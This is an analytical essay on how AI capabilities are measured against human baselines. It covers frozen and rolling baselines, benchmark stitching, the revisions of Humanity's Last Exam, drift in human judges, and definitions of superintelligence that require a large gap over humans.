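*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median estimate of about three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. It weights each task by its economic value in 2020, measured by how much employers spent on it.

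The year matters because automation changes the weights. Suppose employers spend $20 of every $100 on tasks that AI then takes over. If AI cuts the price of those tasks by 90% and employers buy the same amount, they spend $2 on them and $80 on everything else. AI then does 20% of the work by the old weights but only 2.4% by the new ones. If the weights keep changing, AI could take over one large group of tasks after another and still seem to do little. Davidson expects automated tasks' share of the economy to shrink in this way, which is a good reason to keep the weights fixed.

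An earlier draft summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, used the task weights of 2022 instead. This could change which AI reaches the 20% mark, but not which reaches 100% of a given list, because that AI has to do every task regardless of weight.

A fixed list also omits tasks that don't exist yet. Davidson concedes in a note that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones.

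Economists who study new kinds of jobs provide the best historical evidence of how much a task list can miss. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimated in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. They object to the common assumption in economics that human tasks are "finite and static", which implies that automation can only push people into fewer and fewer activities.

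Autor and colleagues draw their evidence from an index that census staff use to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. Each edition lists about 35,000 occupational titles. When staff repeatedly meet a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether to add it. The researchers compared successive editions and removed titles that were only new names for old jobs. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "technician, wind turbine" in 2010.

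The 60% is approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If a quarter of the titles in an occupation were new, the team assumed that a quarter of its workers held them, and they checked this assumption against individual records from 1940. Occupations with more new titles did have more workers in them, but the number of workers rose less than the assumption implies.

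A new title also doesn't always mean a new ability. "Sommelier" entered the index only in 2010, though people had recommended wine in restaurants long before. Many new jobs, such as solar panel electrician, are specialised versions of old ones. A machine that could do everything people did for a living in 1940 might therefore be able to do much more than 40% of the work of 2018. Still, nobody in 1940 could have included maintaining wind turbines or defending computer networks in a list of tasks.

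### Full automation of a list with people still at work

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks in 2026, and by 2036 AI does all of them better and more cheaply than people. AI has then automated 100% of the frozen 2026 list. But 40 new tasks have appeared, and AI can do only 25 of them, so it does 125 of 140 tasks, or 89%, and people work on the other 15.

People could still have work even if AI were better at all 140. If AI were too scarce to do everything, its owners would use it where it adds the most value and leave the rest to people. The law may also require a human signature, or customers may prefer a human teacher. Such restrictions affect employment, though it makes sense for the survey questions to leave them out when the subject is ability.

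New tasks don't guarantee new jobs for people, though. In Autor and colleagues' data, new job titles appeared mainly where inventions improved or extended what an occupation produces. Inventions that took over workers' existing tasks did not lead to new titles. Automation's harm to employment also seems to have grown since 1980, while the benefit from inventions that improve or extend an occupation's output has not. Automation may also create new tasks for machines, which the team could not measure.

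All of this happened before AI could do many kinds of work. A company that invents a new task in 2036 may give it to an AI on the first day, so it never becomes a human job. The history since 1940 is therefore good evidence that any fixed list will become incomplete, but weaker evidence that people will do the missing tasks.

Most of an office's staff could also lose their jobs long before AI can do every task on the list. If AI can do 70% of the tasks, the employer may reorganise the remaining 30% and keep a third of the staff.

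### A legal standard that moves by design

Patent law has used a moving human baseline for decades. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a "person skilled in the art", an imaginary worker with ordinary skill in the field who knows what others have published. As ordinary workers gain knowledge and better tools, more inventions become obvious without legislators having to rewrite the law.

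Patent law judges each invention against a skilled person at the time of the application. A court hearing a dispute in 2035 about a 2026 application, for example, has to imagine the skilled person of 2026. Forecasters could likewise compare each AI system with people using their usual tools on the day of its release. The baseline would then be updated for each new system, and later improvements in human tools would not change earlier results.

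The law professor Ryan Abbott argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that patent law should assume its imaginary skilled person uses AI once inventive AI is standard in a field, and should eventually replace that person with an AI. As AI improves, more and more inventions would then be obvious, until hardly anything could qualify for a patent.

One reply is that patents also pay for the work that follows an idea. An AI may suggest a drug in an afternoon, but the company still has to spend years on clinical trials, and it may not do so if competitors can copy the result. Another reply is that the best AI may belong to a few companies, so it is not an ordinary tool. Abbott partly answers the second reply, since he would wait until AI is standard in the field. The first seems stronger, though governments could reward clinical trials in some other way and still treat the idea as obvious.

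Both sides are arguing about which inventions deserve a reward. If ideas come to take almost no effort to produce, a standard that no invention can meet may be right for that purpose, but it would be useless for measuring AI.

### Which date suits which purpose

For labour substitution, the rolling baseline is the best of the three, provided the task list is also kept up to date. An employer in 2030 compares the AI alone with the AI plus a translator who uses it well, and keeps the translator if the improvement is worth more than the salary. Whether the AI can outperform a translator of 2026 doesn't affect her decision. The rolling comparison also avoids the copying problem. If most employers take a year to adopt new tools, a baseline that lags by one year may predict hiring better.

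A rolling baseline can be badly misleading as a measure of danger. In the earlier example where human and AI output both grow by 50% a year, the AI never exceeds half of the rolling baseline, but after ten years it produces 29 times as much as people did at the start. If the output were designs for biological weapons, the AI would not be much safer just because experts with the latest tools could produce twice as many. A frozen baseline is better here, because human bodies will be about as vulnerable in 2035 as in 2025.

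Computer security is different, because defenders can improve their systems. An AI that matches the best hackers of 2025 might do little harm in 2035 if everyone has fixed the flaws those hackers used. But hospitals and small companies update slowly, so a lagged baseline is probably the most informative for them, with the lag set to the time they take to install new defences.

Comparisons across years need a frozen baseline. If the AI's score rises from 80% to 90% of human performance, readers should know that the AI improved and the people didn't get worse. A rolling baseline could hide rapid progress by both the AI and the people.

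Freezing a baseline works only if someone records it in time. LEAP's definition refers to the 2025 performance of professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, but nobody measured this across all those occupations that year. If the panel votes in 2045, its members will have to remember or guess how good a top accountant was in 2025. A baseline covering fewer occupations would be less complete but easier to check, provided researchers keep the tasks, the people's work and the scoring rules. METR's trouble in finding programmers who will work without AI suggests that, for some occupations, there may be little time left to record a baseline.

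## Revising tests and baselines without losing comparability

When researchers replace a test or a human baseline, readers still want to compare the new scores with the old ones. Designers of IQ tests have dealt with this problem for decades.

An IQ score compares a person with a norm, the results of a sample of people who took the test when it was new. The publisher sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans' scores had risen by about three points a decade since the 1930s, and psychologists now call this rise the Flynn effect. An old norm therefore gives people who take the test today scores that are too high, because it compares them with people who did worse. Publishers respond by renorming the test, which means testing a new sample and setting its average at 100.

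Suppose the sample of 2000 averaged 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 10, and a sample of 2020 averages 54 with the same spread. Someone who gets 60 answers right in 2020 has an IQ of

100 + 15 × (60 − 50)/10 = 115

by the old norm and

100 + 15 × (60 − 54)/10 = 109

by the new one. To convert an old-norm score, you subtract six points. The 60 correct answers stay the same, so a record with the raw score and the year of the norm remains readable after any number of renormings.

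Six IQ points can matter a great deal in death-penalty cases. American states cannot legally execute people with an intellectual disability, and the definition usually includes an IQ of about 70 or below, so lawyers argue over whether to adjust scores based on old norms.

The rate of three points a decade is a past average, and the scores of young men in Norway and Denmark have fallen since the 1990s. Giving the old and new editions to the same people is a safer way to measure the difference. Flynn's evidence came from people who had taken two tests with norms set at different times. AI researchers can likewise run the same models on the old and new editions of a benchmark.

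### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Few AI models from different years have scores on the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) nevertheless put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They call this form of linking "stitching".

Each model *m* has an ability C_m. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which is steep if its questions are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to hard. The predicted score is

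score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fitting works as follows:

1. Collect the scores and drop models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because they do little to connect the tests.
2. Start with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
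3. Adjust all of these numbers together to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
4. Fix the zero point and the unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would change no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

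In an invented example, test A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and nobody yet knows how hard test B is.

| Model | Test A | Test B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | – | 0 |
| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | – | 88% | 3 |

To undo the S-curve, take ln(p/(1 − p)) of each score. This turns 12% into about −2, 50% into 0, 73% into 1 and 88% into 2. On test A the result is simply the model's ability, so W is at 0, X at 1 and Y at 2. The scores of X and Y on test B then require

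α(1 − D) = −2 and α(2 − D) = 0,

which gives a difficulty D of 2 and a slope α of 2. Z's 88% on test B means that 2(C − 2) = 2, so its ability C is 3. W and Z never took the same test, but the scale puts them three units apart. It also predicts that Z would score 95% on test A and W only 2% on test B.

Test B has two unknowns, so the example needs at least two shared models, but two are not really enough for a reliable estimate. If Y had scored 90% on test A instead of 88%, Z's estimated ability would be 3.4, even though Z never took test A. With dozens of shared models, such errors partly cancel out, but a new benchmark rarely has that many.

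On the real scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The pace seems to have nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A single benchmark could easily have missed this, because each covers a narrow range of ability. However, when Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data without any acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time.

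The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Programming tests are therefore more useful to someone who only wants to know about programming. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any data.

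The scale is least reliable at its ends. On test A, a score of 98% corresponds to an ability of 3.9 and a score of 99% to 4.6, so one more correct answer in a hundred raises the ability estimate by 0.7 units. The same happens near zero, and Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. If a model answered every question on the hardest test correctly, the data would give only a minimum for its ability.

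### Where people fall on the scale

An ability score of 2.65 means little by itself. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (early 2026) adds people to the scale by treating each human group as another model. The lab collected human scores from earlier studies and fitted them together with the AI scores.

| Group | Estimated ability | Main human scores behind it |
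|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 34.5% on MMLU (exam questions), 88.4% on ScienceQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 96.8% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 40% on the hardest MATH problems, 72.4% on OSWorld (computer use) |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, 79.6% on PRBench Finance |
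| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on GeoBench, 90% on the hardest MATH problems |

GPT-5 had an ability of 2.81 on this scale, between a single expert and a committee. These numbers can't be compared with those of Ho and colleagues, because the lab changed the set of benchmarks and the zero point.

The lab left out eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI, including ARC-AGI. With them included, average people ranked above domain experts. The average people had mostly taken the easy puzzles, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests.

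The order of the groups is plausible, but the evidence for the exact numbers is weak. The generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing. Their 40% on MATH comes from one computer science student. The committee's 79.6% is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, not a test score.

The top level has the weakest evidence. The lab describes top performers as people such as Fields Medal winners, but the level's value of 4.53 is based on a top GeoBench player and a university student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Under the formula, raising a score from 90% to 95% moves a person from 2.2/α to 2.9/α above a test's difficulty, so a few more correct answers from one student could have moved the level considerably.

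The lab extended the trend of the best models and forecast that AI would match the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval does not account for uncertainty about the human level.

That forecast has since changed. The lab's late August 2026 update, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, estimates four abilities instead of one. It also puts some human scores in different groups. It now classes the Olympiad medallist as a domain expert and assigns the 89.8% on MMLU, an estimate based on the 95th percentile of students, to top high-school performers.

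| Ability | Where the best models stood in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group | – |
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | About level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Long practical tasks ("agentic capabilities") | Reaching skilled generalists | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
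| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody ran them on the best models | – |

So there is no longer a single date for AI to overtake top performers. It has probably passed them on science, although the lab thinks these tests depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do research. The puzzle forecast is uncertain because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the lab had to assume an order for most of the human groups to get a stable answer. Four of its ten runs still placed the human groups differently and put the best models below average people on puzzles. The update also came out before GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so the forecast of mid-2028 may already be too late.

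### When the judges change

Some measures of AI have no answer key and rely on human judges. If the judges become stricter, an unchanged system will seem to get worse.

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so changes to the models could not explain a change in the verdicts.

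For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But voters' judgments of which model was better stayed stable. In 2024, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend over time.

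A change in who votes can't explain all of this, because the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. However, Chen and colleagues identify voters by network address, which does not always correspond to one person. Newcomers' first votes were also harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Harder prompts are another possible cause. Adjusting for the prompts' language, type and difficulty reduced the trend only to 1.63 points, but the data did not include the prompts themselves. The most likely explanation is that people got used to better AI.

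The correction works whatever the cause, as long as the change affects all models about equally. For each of 18 unchanged models, Chen and colleagues measured how much harsher the votes became on pairs without that model and subtracted this from the model's own trend. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, though three models still had a significant upward trend.

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 24% in July. If the rejection rate for the reference pairs rises by eight percentage points over the same months, only one point of the model's nine-point increase needs another explanation.

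A company should subtract the drift if it wants to know whether its model has deteriorated, but not if it wants to know whether customers are satisfied, since their higher expectations are real. This is the same choice as between a frozen and a rolling baseline, applied to the judges' standards. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the figures both with and without the drift subtracted.

A single reference item is much less useful than thousands of votes. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one written by a human. The human idea was the same in both waves, but the participants did not know this in advance.

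Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall drift. There is much stronger evidence that the ratings were inconsistent between the two waves. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the team could be confident that the change was more than noise.

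Between the waves, the team tuned the AI's selection of ideas to the first ratings. The second set of ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared after the team corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. With only one repeated idea per person, that correction adds a lot of noise. A panel that will vote on AGI decades from now, such as LEAP's, would need many reference items. It could store samples of human and AI work from 2025 and have the future judges rate them alongside the new system's work.

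### The revisions of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts, published by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) described it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" and reported a best model score of 8%. When the journal *Nature* published the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), that sentence no longer included the words "the final". In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE.

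The 8% and 74.2% scores are not fully comparable because Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools and the questions had changed. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the revisions. In April 2025 the makers removed questions that contained errors or that a web search could easily answer, and added some replacements. They moved the old results to a separate "Legacy" leaderboard and found that models scored about the same on both versions.

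In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, its continually updated copy of Humanity's Last Exam. The Center corrected errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. HLE-Rolling is meant for use once models reach the highest score that the remaining errors in the original exam allow.

| Version | Questions | A score |
|---|---|---|
| First version, January 2025 | 3,000 | 8%, the best at the time |
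| Final version, April 2025 | 2,500 | 54.8%, the best on Scale Labs' leaderboard |
| Questions without images | 2,158 | 55.5%, Claude Fable 5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68%, Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 |

The third row comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which leaves out questions with images so that it can compare more models. HLE-Diamond is a refined version from the exam's makers. Half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and models answer them without tools. The company reported the 68% when it announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. The 68% and 74.2% scores don't show that HLE-Diamond is the harder exam, because the models and tools differed as well as the questions.

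Correcting a test and making it harder can move an unchanged model's score in opposite directions. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The test's makers remove 50 questions with wrong answer keys, all of which had been counted against the model, and its score rises from 60% to 63%. They then replace 100 easy questions that it had answered correctly with harder ones, of which it gets half right, and its score falls to 58%.

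The low starting score was also partly by design. Experts submitted more than 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 that several leading models got wrong went on to human review. Those models were bound to score badly, and an equally good model that had not been used to filter the questions would probably have scored slightly higher. But neither this filtering nor the revisions can explain more than a small part of the rise from 8% to 74.2%, so AI did get much better at such questions.

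### Five rules for revising a test

Test makers should announce revisions in advance. If they wait until a system has passed the test, nobody can tell whether they would have changed it anyway. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because the benchmark was saturated, and said that this update brought forward parts of a larger one. It would be even better for test makers to publish the condition for replacing a test, such as five models scoring above 90%, when the test first appears.

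Test makers can keep scores comparable by running the old and new versions on the same systems. As the stitching example shows, this takes more than two shared systems, and their scores must not be too close to 0 or 100% on either test. The new version therefore has to be ready before the old one saturates. When the human baseline changes, the same systems should also be compared against both the old and new human results.

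Every version of a benchmark should be dated, because a revision can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index on 24 July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). On 6 August it scored 63, because Artificial Analysis had updated some of the tests and their grading. Without the dates, a reader might think that the model had improved, or that a later model with a score of 62 was better than Opus 5 had been in July.

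A revised test should keep some reference items, such as old questions, stored answers or unchanged models. Models with downloadable weights are especially useful, because a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. The reference point can also change. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis tied the ratings on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, to human performance. The current version instead uses a DeepSeek model as its reference, with a rating of 1600. Comparing ratings from the two versions requires a conversion.

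Referees should not rescore past forecasts on a new test. Suppose someone predicted in early 2025 that AI would score at least 71% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by the end of November 2026, with any tools allowed. The prediction came true when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. If a referee switched to HLE-Diamond because it is the better test, and used Claude Opus 5.5's score of 68%, the same prediction would fail. The new test should be used only for questions asked about it after the switch. If nobody can run the old test any more, the referee can use a successor only if the question specified the successor and the conversion in advance.

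### When a revision moves the goalposts

When a machine passes a test and someone proposes a harder one, others often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, collects the usual examples. Chess was a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue won in 1997, then seemed less important. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and got little news coverage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once machines gain an ability people thought uniquely human, people dismiss it as merely mechanical to keep humans special.

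After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, people had good reason to look for a better test of general intelligence. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess, so its victory was strong evidence that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence. But anyone who had predicted that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the champion was wrong, and should have admitted it before proposing another test.

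Revising a test counts as moving the goalposts if it hides a failed prediction, or if the person revising it would have kept the old test had the result been different. Someone who would have treated a failed Turing test as evidence against AI can't call the test meaningless once AI passes. A company also moves the goalposts if it weakens its criteria for AGI to fit its latest model.

Money can depend on how AGI is defined. According to Scientific American, an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI requires an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights last until it does. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify what "most" means or which humans to compare. If the panel chose its interpretation only after OpenAI made its claim,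 the losing side would have good grounds to argue that the standard had changed.

Sometimes a baseline shifts without anyone deciding to change it. The average model on Chatbot Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters that month rejected both answers in 20.6% of comparisons, slightly more than the 19.4% of May 2023. The voters were judging honestly, but someone who relied on these rejection rates would have missed most of the progress.

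The charge doesn't apply to HLE-Rolling, because the original questions and the scores on them remain available. But it would be fair if someone cited a low score on a future version to argue that AI had never mastered the 2025 exam.

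## Whether requiring a large gap over humans removes the ambiguity

Choosing the people, tools and date for a human baseline takes a lot of work, and revising the baseline later takes more. A gap requirement, which counts an AI as superintelligent only if it exceeds humans by a stated large margin or in kind, seems to make this work unnecessary. We can say that a jet is faster than people without specifying the runner or the shoes. If a superintelligence is that far ahead, it hardly matters whether the legal translator may use her terminology database.

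Several definitions of superintelligence include such a gap, but they describe it in different ways.

### A gap in kind

*Superintelligence 5*, written for a reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence described in Bostrom's 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at tasks that they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no better or faster at what they can do. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo add that a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

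A gap in quality is a difference in kind, which Bostrom explains by comparing humans with other animals, or people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it. According to the reading-group summary, it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a factor. A mind that runs ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but it is unclear what a mind of ten times the quality would do.

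The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar comparison in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. A program that worked exactly like a good human researcher, but a thousand times faster, would therefore not even reach AI+, though it would be superintelligent in Bostrom's first sense.

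The mouse comparison doesn't specify how to measure "as far beyond." Suppose a mouse scores 1 on an intelligence test and the most intelligent human scores 100. The human leads by 99 points, so an equal lead over the human would put AI++ at 199. But the human's score is also 100 times the mouse's, and an equal ratio would put AI++ at 10,000.

Chalmers argues that AI+ would lead to AI++, but he concedes that if this argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. He also considers requiring a fixed multiple, such as 100 times human intelligence, but this helps only if we would call a system with 100 times the human score superintelligent.

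### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project defines ASI as AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Suppose the median professional scores M = 50 and the best human scores B = 100. On an ordinary linear scale, the threshold is

B + 2(B − M) = 100 + 2 × 50 = 200.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances are equal ratios. The best human is twice as good as the median, so twice that distance is a factor of four:

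B × (B/M)² = 100 × 2² = 400.

An AI whose score grows by 50% a year needs 1.7 years to get from 200 to 400.

Better tools can lower the threshold even though people perform better with them. Suppose new software helps ordinary professionals most, lifting the median to 90 and the best to 110. The linear threshold falls from 200 to 110 + 2 × 20 = 150, and the logarithmic one falls from 400 to 164. An AI that scores 160 would then count as superintelligent by the linear threshold without having improved. Tools that mainly help the best people raise the threshold. If the median stays at 50 and the best rises to 150, the linear threshold rises to 350.

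The project's notes contain a more careful method, which works in four steps:

1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced the relevant population, for example from parallel Earths.
2. Find the percentile that the AI would reach among them.
3. Convert this percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median, as on a bell curve.
4. Require the AI's lead over the best human, in standard deviations, to be twice the best human's lead over the median.

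An ASI must therefore be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the best human is. Percentiles don't depend on the scale, because someone who beats 99% of people on a linear scale also beats 99% on a logarithmic one. This seems to remove the choice between 200 and 400.

The method depends on the scores of people who have never existed. If the best human is one in a thousand, she is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and an ASI has to be 9.3 above it. Only about one person in 10²⁰ would be that good, and 10²⁰ is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. Such a person would score 200 if scores follow a bell curve, but 400 if the logarithms of the scores do. Both curves fit the real median and the real best human, so choosing between them is a guess, which leaves the same ambiguity as choosing a scale.

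The notes also replace the actual median professional with a hypothetical one, the median if everyone who took the SAT had trained professionally for the task. This is sensible because some professions admit only very talented people, so their median member is close to their best, and an AI would need only a small lead to qualify. But nobody can test the hypothetical population either.

Requiring a large gap also doesn't settle which tasks count. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that a forecast about "virtually all" cognitive tasks is useless until somebody defines "virtually". For ASI, the notes specify 95% of remote jobs in the United States. That is much clearer, but even an enormous lead in those jobs would not show how AI performs in the other 5%.

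### A margin that shrinks as the test grows

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, divides tasks into families and compares the AI with teams of experts on each. At the scale's top level, superintelligence, the AI must beat the experts by a standardised margin. For a family of n tasks, the margin is

m = average lead / (σ/√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the lead from task to task. The suggested requirement is a margin of at least 2.

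The divisor σ/√n is a standard error, so this tests statistical significance. A passing AI's lead is probably not luck, but it can still be tiny. Suppose an AI beats the experts by one percentage point on average, and σ is ten points. With 25 tasks in the family, the standard error is 2 points and the margin is 0.5, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5 points and the margin is 2, so the same AI passes. With 10,000 tasks, an AI would pass with a lead of 0.2 points.

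Chojecki's top level also has conditions on things like cost and the AI's ability to improve itself, so a system couldn't reach it through a tiny lead alone. But the margin doesn't require a large gap over humans. Dividing by σ instead of the standard error would come closer to requiring one, because a lead of two standard deviations is large however many tasks the test contains.

### More humans instead of a larger margin

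A definition can also raise the human baseline. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, requires an ASI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts drawn from the whole population on virtually all tasks.

They then specify that the AI should reliably beat tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010, and should take a tenth of the time or less. The group of experts is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large company.

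The limit to 2010 technology is meant to prevent a version of the copying problem. If people could use any technology, they could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, so no machine could ever surpass them. Genewein and colleagues judge that even the enormous group they describe could not build a superintelligence in ten years with 2010 technology.

Nobody will run this test. At $100,000 a year each, 20,000 experts working for ten years would cost $20 billion per problem, and they would have to forget what they have learned since 2010. The history of real research fields could serve as a rough substitute, but the AI has probably read those fields' results.

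### Errors that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky describes superintelligence partly by what people can't do. An AI is epistemically efficient relative to humans if they can't predict the direction of its errors. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun may be wrong, but nobody should be able to say in advance that it will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the AI will already have allowed for that. An AI is instrumentally efficient if people can't think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. A superintelligence should be efficient in both senses relative to every person and group.

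This standard needs no units, so it avoids the problem with scales, but it doesn't measure a gap. Yudkowsky uses the stock market for comparison because hardly anyone can predict a 20% rise in Microsoft's share price without private information, yet few people would call the market a superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues considered requiring that even a large group of people can't improve on the AI's work, a standard they call "human obsolescence", but decided against it for two reasons. First, if people can use AI to greatly extend their own abilities, the standard could be far higher than intended. Second, they think the name would mislead readers, because even an AI that gains nothing from human thinking needs people to direct it towards results that people want.

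| Definition | Humans to surpass | Required gap | Date and tools of the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | The typical human mind | Much more intelligent in quality | Not specified |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | As large as the gap between that human and a mouse | "Current human standards", in a paper of 2010 |
| ASI (AI Futures Project) | The best humans | Twice their lead over the median professional | "Present day" |
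| Top level (Chojecki) | Teams of experts | Two standard errors | The same limits as the AI |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | A reliably better result in a tenth of the time | Technology of 2010 |
| Efficiency (Yudkowsky) | Every person and group | No error or better plan that they can identify | Not specified |

Three of the six definitions include a date for the human baseline, which would be unnecessary if a large gap made the baseline irrelevant.

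### What a gap does to the disputed cases

Suppose people disagree about the human baseline for some kind of work. One chooses the best person working alone, who scores 100. Another chooses a team with the latest software, which scores 180, and others choose something in between. Requiring a large gap works in the sense that an AI that scores 300 beats all of these baselines, so everyone can agree that it is superhuman without agreeing on a baseline.

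The AI beats every baseline even without a gap requirement. The requirement changes the verdict only for systems closer to the baselines, and there it shifts the range of disputed scores without narrowing it. If an AI must exceed the baseline by 100 points, the candidate thresholds run from 200 to 280 instead of from 100 to 180, so the disputed range is still 80 points wide.

The dispute does become shorter if the AI's score grows exponentially, because the AI gains more points per year at a higher level. If candidate baselines run from b₁ to b₂, the required lead is G, and the AI's score grows at the logarithmic rate a, the time between the first and last crossing is

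ln[(b₂ + G)/(b₁ + G)] / a.

With growth of 50% a year, a is ln 1.5 = 0.405. The table assumes that the AI starts at 50.

| Requirement | Thresholds | Years until the AI reaches the lowest threshold | Length of the dispute in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 100 to 180 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| A lead of 100 | 200 to 280 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Twice the baseline | 200 to 360 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| A lead of 50 according to some, 150 according to others | 150 to 330 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
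| A lead of 1,000 | 1,100 to 1,180 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

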